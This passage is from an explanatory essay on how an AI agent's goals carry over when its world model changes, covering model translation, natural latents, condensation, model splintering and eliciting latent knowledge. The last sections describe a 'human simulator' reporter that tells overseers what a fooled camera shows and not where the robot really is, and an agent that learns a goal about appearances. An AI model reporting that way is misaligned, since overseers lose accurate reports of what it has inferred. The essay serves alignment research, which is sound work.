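| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end cells of the new model match the end cells of the old one, and so do the cells next to them. The new middle cell counts half as one old middle cell and half as the other. The goal "utility 1 in old cell 4" becomes utility 1 in new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else. The agent will walk to the right end, as its programmer intended.

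A goal about a middle cell translates less well. If the agent wanted to be in old cell 3, the translated goal gives 0.496 to new cell 3 and 1 to new cell 4, so the agent goes to cell 4. That is correct if the programmer chose cell 3 because it was next to the right end. But if the programmer chose it because there is a charger two steps from the left end, the charger is in new cell 3, and the agent will stay in the cell beside it and never charge. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the four-cell model, so the agent can't tell from that model which one the programmer meant.

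The imitation isn't perfect either. To predict a move right from new cell 2, the agent translates to old cell 2, moves to old cell 3 and translates back. It arrives in new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and in new cell 3, the correct answer, with only 0.283. This prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), or 1.8 bits, to the total that the program minimises.

De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for most cells, but new cell 3 returns to itself with probability only 0.276, and cells 2 and 4 are each more likely results. Some loss is unavoidable because, when five cells are mapped through four, their probabilities of returning to themselves can add up to at most 4. Here they add up to 3.7.

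### Limits of matching by structure

De Blanc offers the method as a starting point. He says it applies only to models of this type and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the models use different time steps, or if their states are continuous.

Ignoring labels also has a drawback. In the earlier example, the corridor is either red or blue, and the sensor can't detect the colour. Suppose the agent wants to stand on a red floor and moves to a five-cell model that also has two undetectable colours. A map that matches red with red gets exactly the same score as one that matches red with blue, so which one the agent uses depends on the random numbers it started from.

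The method also compares only the two models and ignores the evidence that led the agent to replace one with the other. That evidence often shows how the old states relate to the new ones. For example, if the agent watched a builder insert a cell between cells 2 and 3, it knows that old cell 3 is now cell 4, but if the builder added the cell at the right end, old cell 3 is still cell 3. Similarly, a new theory of physics can explain why the old one worked at low speeds.

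A more detailed model also makes the old goal ambiguous, even when nobody disputes the map. Suppose the four cells have utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new model divides each cell into ten positions. If φ takes each position to the cell that contains it, the last ten positions all have utility 4, so an agent that has reached the first of them has no reason to go further. But the programmer may have meant that further right is always better. In that case position *x* should have a utility of x/10 + 0.45, which averages to the old utility within each cell. Both utility functions fit the old goal equally well. A map that blends neighbouring cells near their borders would smooth the steps in the first function, but to choose between the two, the agent needs some preference about utility functions themselves, such as favouring smooth ones.

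### Natural latents

Designers could state a goal in terms that any adequate new model must contain, instead of translating the goal after the model has changed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give some reason to think that such terms exist. In *Natural Latents*, they point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word.

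Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. When a single agent revises its model, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. If it is, Alice's goals carry over, because we can work out the state of her variable from the state of Bob's and look up its utility.

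The answer depends on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. The variable therefore accounts for everything that connects the two observations.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is also redundant.

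For example, suppose a lamp is red or green with equal probability, and two cameras photograph it. Each photo shows the lamp's colour and a speck of dust, which is on the left or the right at random, independently of the speck in the other photo. The colour is a natural latent because we can work it out from either photo alone, and once we know it, the first photo doesn't help us predict the second.

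Now suppose Bob's latent variable is everything in the first photo, both the colour and the speck. This satisfies mediation because the two specks are unrelated, and Alice can read off the colour from Bob's variable. If instead Alice had chosen everything in the first photo and Bob had chosen only the colour, she could learn nothing about the speck from his variable, so she would lose any goal about it.

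The proof works the same way. To see that redundancy is enough, suppose Alice can calculate her variable from either observation. For any fixed value of Bob's variable, the two observations are independent, so her two results are independent too. But the results always agree, and independent quantities that always agree can't vary. Bob's value therefore fixes Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. His variable must determine Alice's in both cases, so she must be able to calculate hers from either observation alone.

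In realistic cases the conditions hold only approximately, but the theorem still applies, with errors measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate one example. Carol, who knows nothing about a coin's bias, tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. From the second batch, she can infer which side was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This uncertainty comes almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

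Temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of distant chunks are nearly independent. De Blanc's agent lost its temperature goal when it adopted quantum mechanics. If its programmers had defined temperature as whatever distant chunks of the gas have in common, instead of through the movement of atoms, any new theory that explains those chunks would have to determine the temperature too.

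The length of a corridor is also a natural latent. Suppose an agent that slips on one move in ten doesn't know whether its corridor has four cells or five, and it makes two batches of 20 crossings. Either batch almost certainly reveals the length, and once the length is known, neither batch gives any further information about the other. But the second batch doesn't reveal the agent's position at the tenth move of the first, so that position isn't a natural latent over the two batches. The position might be a natural latent over a different pair of observations, such as images from the agent's own camera and from a camera on the ceiling.

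### What the theorem leaves to be done

The theorem covers only variables that the agent can recover from its observations, so it doesn't apply to the colour of a floor the agent can't detect. It is therefore consistent with the earlier result that a stream can't determine the states behind it.

It also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but an agent usually changes its model because the old one predicted badly. Wentworth and Lorell require the models to agree only about the two chosen observations, so the old model may be wrong about everything else. A scientist who wants a concept to survive the next theory should therefore attach it to parts of the world that the current theory predicts correctly.

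Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be determined without error from either observation alone and accounts for all the dependence between them. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the translation, so two agents who both have a word for temperature still need to discover that their words match.

### Condensation

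Natural latents capture what all of the chosen observations share, but an agent also has concepts that apply to only some of its observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers these too, and is meant to establish when different agents should arrive at the same set of concepts.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains its theory with an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and the clerk looks up the answers in a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the less text fetched in total, the better. Storing the notebooks and thinking about their contents don't count against the total.

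Suppose one question is about fluids and another is about populations. Each answer needs 100 bits about differential equations and 50 bits specific to that question.

| Notebooks | Cost of one question | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 200 | 200 |
| One for each question | 150 | 300 |
| One shared and two specific | 150 | 200 |

The third arrangement is best because the clerk fetches only what is needed, and fetches it only once. To make this possible, the librarian had to put differential equations in their own notebook. In the mathematical version, the questions are variables the agent cares about, and the notebooks are latent variables. A *perfect condensation* is a set of latent variables for which the information that must be read to answer any combination of questions equals the information in the answers.

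Eisenstat proved that if two agents each have an approximately perfect condensation of the same variables, their latent variables approximately correspond. So an agent that organises both its old and new concepts this way can translate between them.

As Demski explains, perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Take two lights that each come on at random and a door that is open exactly when they match. The answer to any one of the three questions (is the first light on, is the second light on, is the door open) takes 1 bit. Any two answers take 2 bits, and so do all three, because two of them determine the third. To match these totals exactly, we would need three notebooks of 1 bit, each shared by two of the questions, and one notebook shared by all three that contains −1 bits, which is impossible.

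Demski also doubts that condensation is a good model of how minds work. It doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and its results depend on assuming that visitors ask several questions at once and that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. He finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they lead to.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) looks for conditions that are loose enough to hold for interesting data and strict enough to give a correspondence between two systems' latent variables. In the best case, the variables match one to one. Under weaker conditions, a small set of latent variables in one system determines each latent variable in the other. A random walk illustrates the difference. We can describe one by its position at the midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Someone else may cut the walk at slightly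 different places. Both descriptions are reasonable, but their variables don't match one to one, because the positions at corresponding cuts are close but not equal.

In such a case, a goal about one old concept could become a goal about several new ones together. In the survey's main worked example, each observation is the sum of a few rolls of hidden biased dice. The survey describes this example as somewhat artificial and calls for better ones.

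### When one goal becomes several

Natural latents and condensation identify cases where translation is safe, but an agent also needs to recognise cases where it isn't. In AI safety research, *model splintering* occurs when a concept that was clear in an old model has no single clear meaning in a more detailed one. For example, a simple model treats all gases alike, while a more detailed one accounts for the size of each gas's molecules. In the second model, "a litre of gas under standard conditions" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

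Suppose programmers train an agent to stand at the right end of a corridor, and in every training corridor the right end is also the brightest cell. The agent's first model records only positions. Its second model also records brightness. Two goals in the second model agree with the old goal on all the training corridors, "be at the right end" and "be in the brightest cell". So does any mixture:

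R = α · (at the right end) + (1 − α) · (in the brightest cell)

for any α between 0 and 1. If the agent then enters a corridor with a lamp in cell 2, the candidates disagree and the old goal has splintered.

More detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the right end is the brightest cell in every corridor the agent ever enters, the candidates always pick out the same cell.

An agent that notices splintering can ask its programmers what they meant. If it can't ask, it can act cautiously, for example by choosing the plan whose worst score under any of the candidates is highest. In the corridor with the lamp, it could also look for a cell that satisfies both descriptions or move the lamp to the right end. Noticing splintering is only a warning and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the right goal. The warning also depends on a judgement about which candidates count. "Be at the right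 end, except on the third of May" fits the training corridors too if no training took place on that date. An agent that considered such candidates would find that its goal had always splintered, so it has to consider only simple ones, and simplicity depends on the language in which it describes its goals.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the agent meets corridors of every kind while its model still records only positions, and carries over the goal "right end" without difficulty. When it later adds brightness, its goal already refers to position in every corridor, including those where the lamp is elsewhere, so it finds no conflict. It would have found one if it had compared its final model directly with the training corridors. The goal became tied to position only because the intermediate model could not represent brightness. The agent should therefore check each new model against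 its original training as well as against the previous model.

### Diamonds and carbon-14

The Arbital article uses the term *utility rebinding* for attaching an old goal to new objects. In its diamond example, the agent would have to move its goal from indivisible carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons. The article says nobody had a candidate formula for this, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

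One proposal is to give the agent a description instead of a pointer to a particular kind of object. To find diamonds, a program would search each new model for things made of six of one kind of particle, six of a second and six of a third, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This works as long as the description fits something in the new model, so the programmers have to guess in advance roughly how diamonds will appear there.

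Another approach is to give the agent a multi-level map of the world. Engineers think about wings when they work out how an aeroplane flies, about atoms when they choose its alloys, and seldom about both together. If an agent's goal referred to the level of jewels and drill bits, a discovery about nuclei might not affect the goal. But according to the article, there is no known theory of how to assign probabilities across such levels.

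Even a successful rebinding raises questions that the old goal didn't settle. An ordinary carbon nucleus has six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so it is heavier, but it forms the same bonds. The old model had only one kind of carbon, so the goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible has no trouble applying the word "person". Once they learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of those parts, they have to decide which parts matter, and they can't settle that by learning more about chimpanzee brains.

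The article therefore suggests separating the two problems. A formal method would attach the goal at least to ordinary carbon and classify carbon-14 as a borderline case, which the agent would then ask its programmers about.

The difficulty can return when the agent tries to ask its programmers, because it needs to know what a programmer is. If its instructions define programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify the people it was supposed to ask. A second set of programmers who could explain what "programmer" means wouldn't solve this, because the agent would have to identify them too.

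### Goals without a bottom level

Part of the difficulty comes from defining utility over complete descriptions of the world. An agent then has to know the most basic components of its world before it can value anything, and it has to start again when those components change in its model.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory of decision that doesn't need complete descriptions. It assigns values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the box". The values only have to be consistent with each other. If *A* and *B* can't both happen, then

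V(A or B) = (P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

so the value of a broad event is the average value of the ways it could happen. An agent can value the diamond without any opinion about what diamonds are made of. When it learns more, it divides the event into finer ones.

Suppose the agent values a diamond in the box at 10, then learns about carbon-14 and believes that 1% of diamonds consist of it. The values of the two kinds must satisfy

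0.99 · V(ordinary) + 0.01 · V(carbon-14) = 10

Ordinary and carbon-14 diamonds could both be worth 10, or ordinary ones could be worth 10.1 and carbon-14 ones nothing. The rule keeps the old value in place, which makes the change of model less drastic, but it doesn't settle how much carbon-14 diamonds are worth. The agent also still has to recognise, in its new model, the event that there is a diamond in the box.

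### Learning the goal from perceptions

The critical commenter on the Arbital article would have an agent learn the word "programmer" from its perceptions, and thinks that such an agent may not need rebinding. Its belief about what the word refers to would change automatically along with its beliefs about physics. Knowing the word would also help the agent find the right physics, since a theory in which programmers could not exist would fit badly with what it had learned about them. Six months and several discussions later, the commenter still considered this a serious objection and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised it independently.

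The corridor with the charger shows the strength of this reply. De Blanc's method couldn't tell whether "cell 3" meant the cell next to the right end or the cell two steps from the left end. Suppose the programmer had instead taught the agent its goal by sounding a bell whenever it was there, and the agent had kept a record of its stream. The corridor always had five cells, although the agent's old model had only four. After the agent adopts the five-cell model, it can go through the record again and work out where it was each time the bell rang. If the bell always rang two successful moves from the left end and two from the right end, the record shows that the goal is cell 3 of the new model.

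This works only if the agent has kept the record, and it can't settle cases that never came up in training. If nobody showed the agent a carbon-14 diamond, for example, it can't learn from rereading the record whether one counts as a diamond.

A more serious problem is that people base labels on what they perceive. If the programmer rings the bell when they see the robot in the right place, then "the robot is in the right place" and "the programmer sees the robot in the right place" fit the record equally well. An agent that learns the second meaning again has a goal about appearances, which model-based utility was supposed to prevent.

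### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity arises when people want to query a trained network. Suppose engineers train a large network to predict the images from a corridor camera. To predict well, it must track the robot's position and anything that might affect the camera. For example, someone could cover the lens with a photograph of the robot at the right end of the corridor. If the network's model covers this possibility, its latent state distinguishes a robot at the right end from a photograph of one, though both produce the same image.

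The engineers want to know where the robot really is, so they train a second, smaller network, a *reporter*, to answer questions in English from the first network's latent state. They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Alignment researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the task of getting the reporter to report what the first network has inferred.

At least two kinds of reporter will do well in training. A *direct translator* reads the robot's position from the latent state and reports it. A *human simulator* predicts what the camera will show and gives the answer a person would give after looking at that image.

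| Situation | Image | Direct translator: "At the right end?" | Human simulator: "At the right end?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at the right end, lens clear | Robot at the right end | Yes | Yes |
| Robot in cell 2, lens clear | Robot in cell 2 | No | No |
| Robot in cell 2, photograph over the lens | Robot at the right end | No | Yes |

Training cases from the first two rows can't separate the two reporters. Cases from the third row could, but only if the engineers notice the photograph. If they don't, they will label those cases "yes", and training will push the reporter towards the human simulator.

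A preference for simple reporters may also favour the human simulator. A direct translator has to connect the network's ontology with ours, and the stranger the network's ontology is, the longer that connection takes to describe. A human simulator needs a description of how people interpret images, and the length of that description doesn't depend on how strange the network's model is. If the translator took 5,000 bits to describe and the simulator 3,000, a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit would favour the simulator by a factor of 2^2,000.

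The engineers can add a second camera. A person who sees both images will notice that they don't match, so a reporter that predicts this person's answers will get the third row right. But someone could cover both lenses with matching photographs, and the reporters would give different answers again.

While both lenses are clear, either image shows the robot's position. If the position also accounts for everything the two images have in common, the natural latents theorem implies that any latent variables that explain the images must determine the position. A direct translator then exists, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it. Once photographs cover both lenses, the images share the position shown in the photographs, and a goal or question attached to the shared information would refer to that position.

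Demski suggests two ways condensation might help with interpreting networks in general. Researchers could treat a trained network's internal activity as the given variables and look for latent variables that condense it well, or they could design networks that organise information this way from the start. In the first case, the researchers' own concepts would match the latent variables they found only if those concepts were also close to a perfect condensation of the same given variables. But a network's activity is a very different set of variables from the ones people usually ask questions about.
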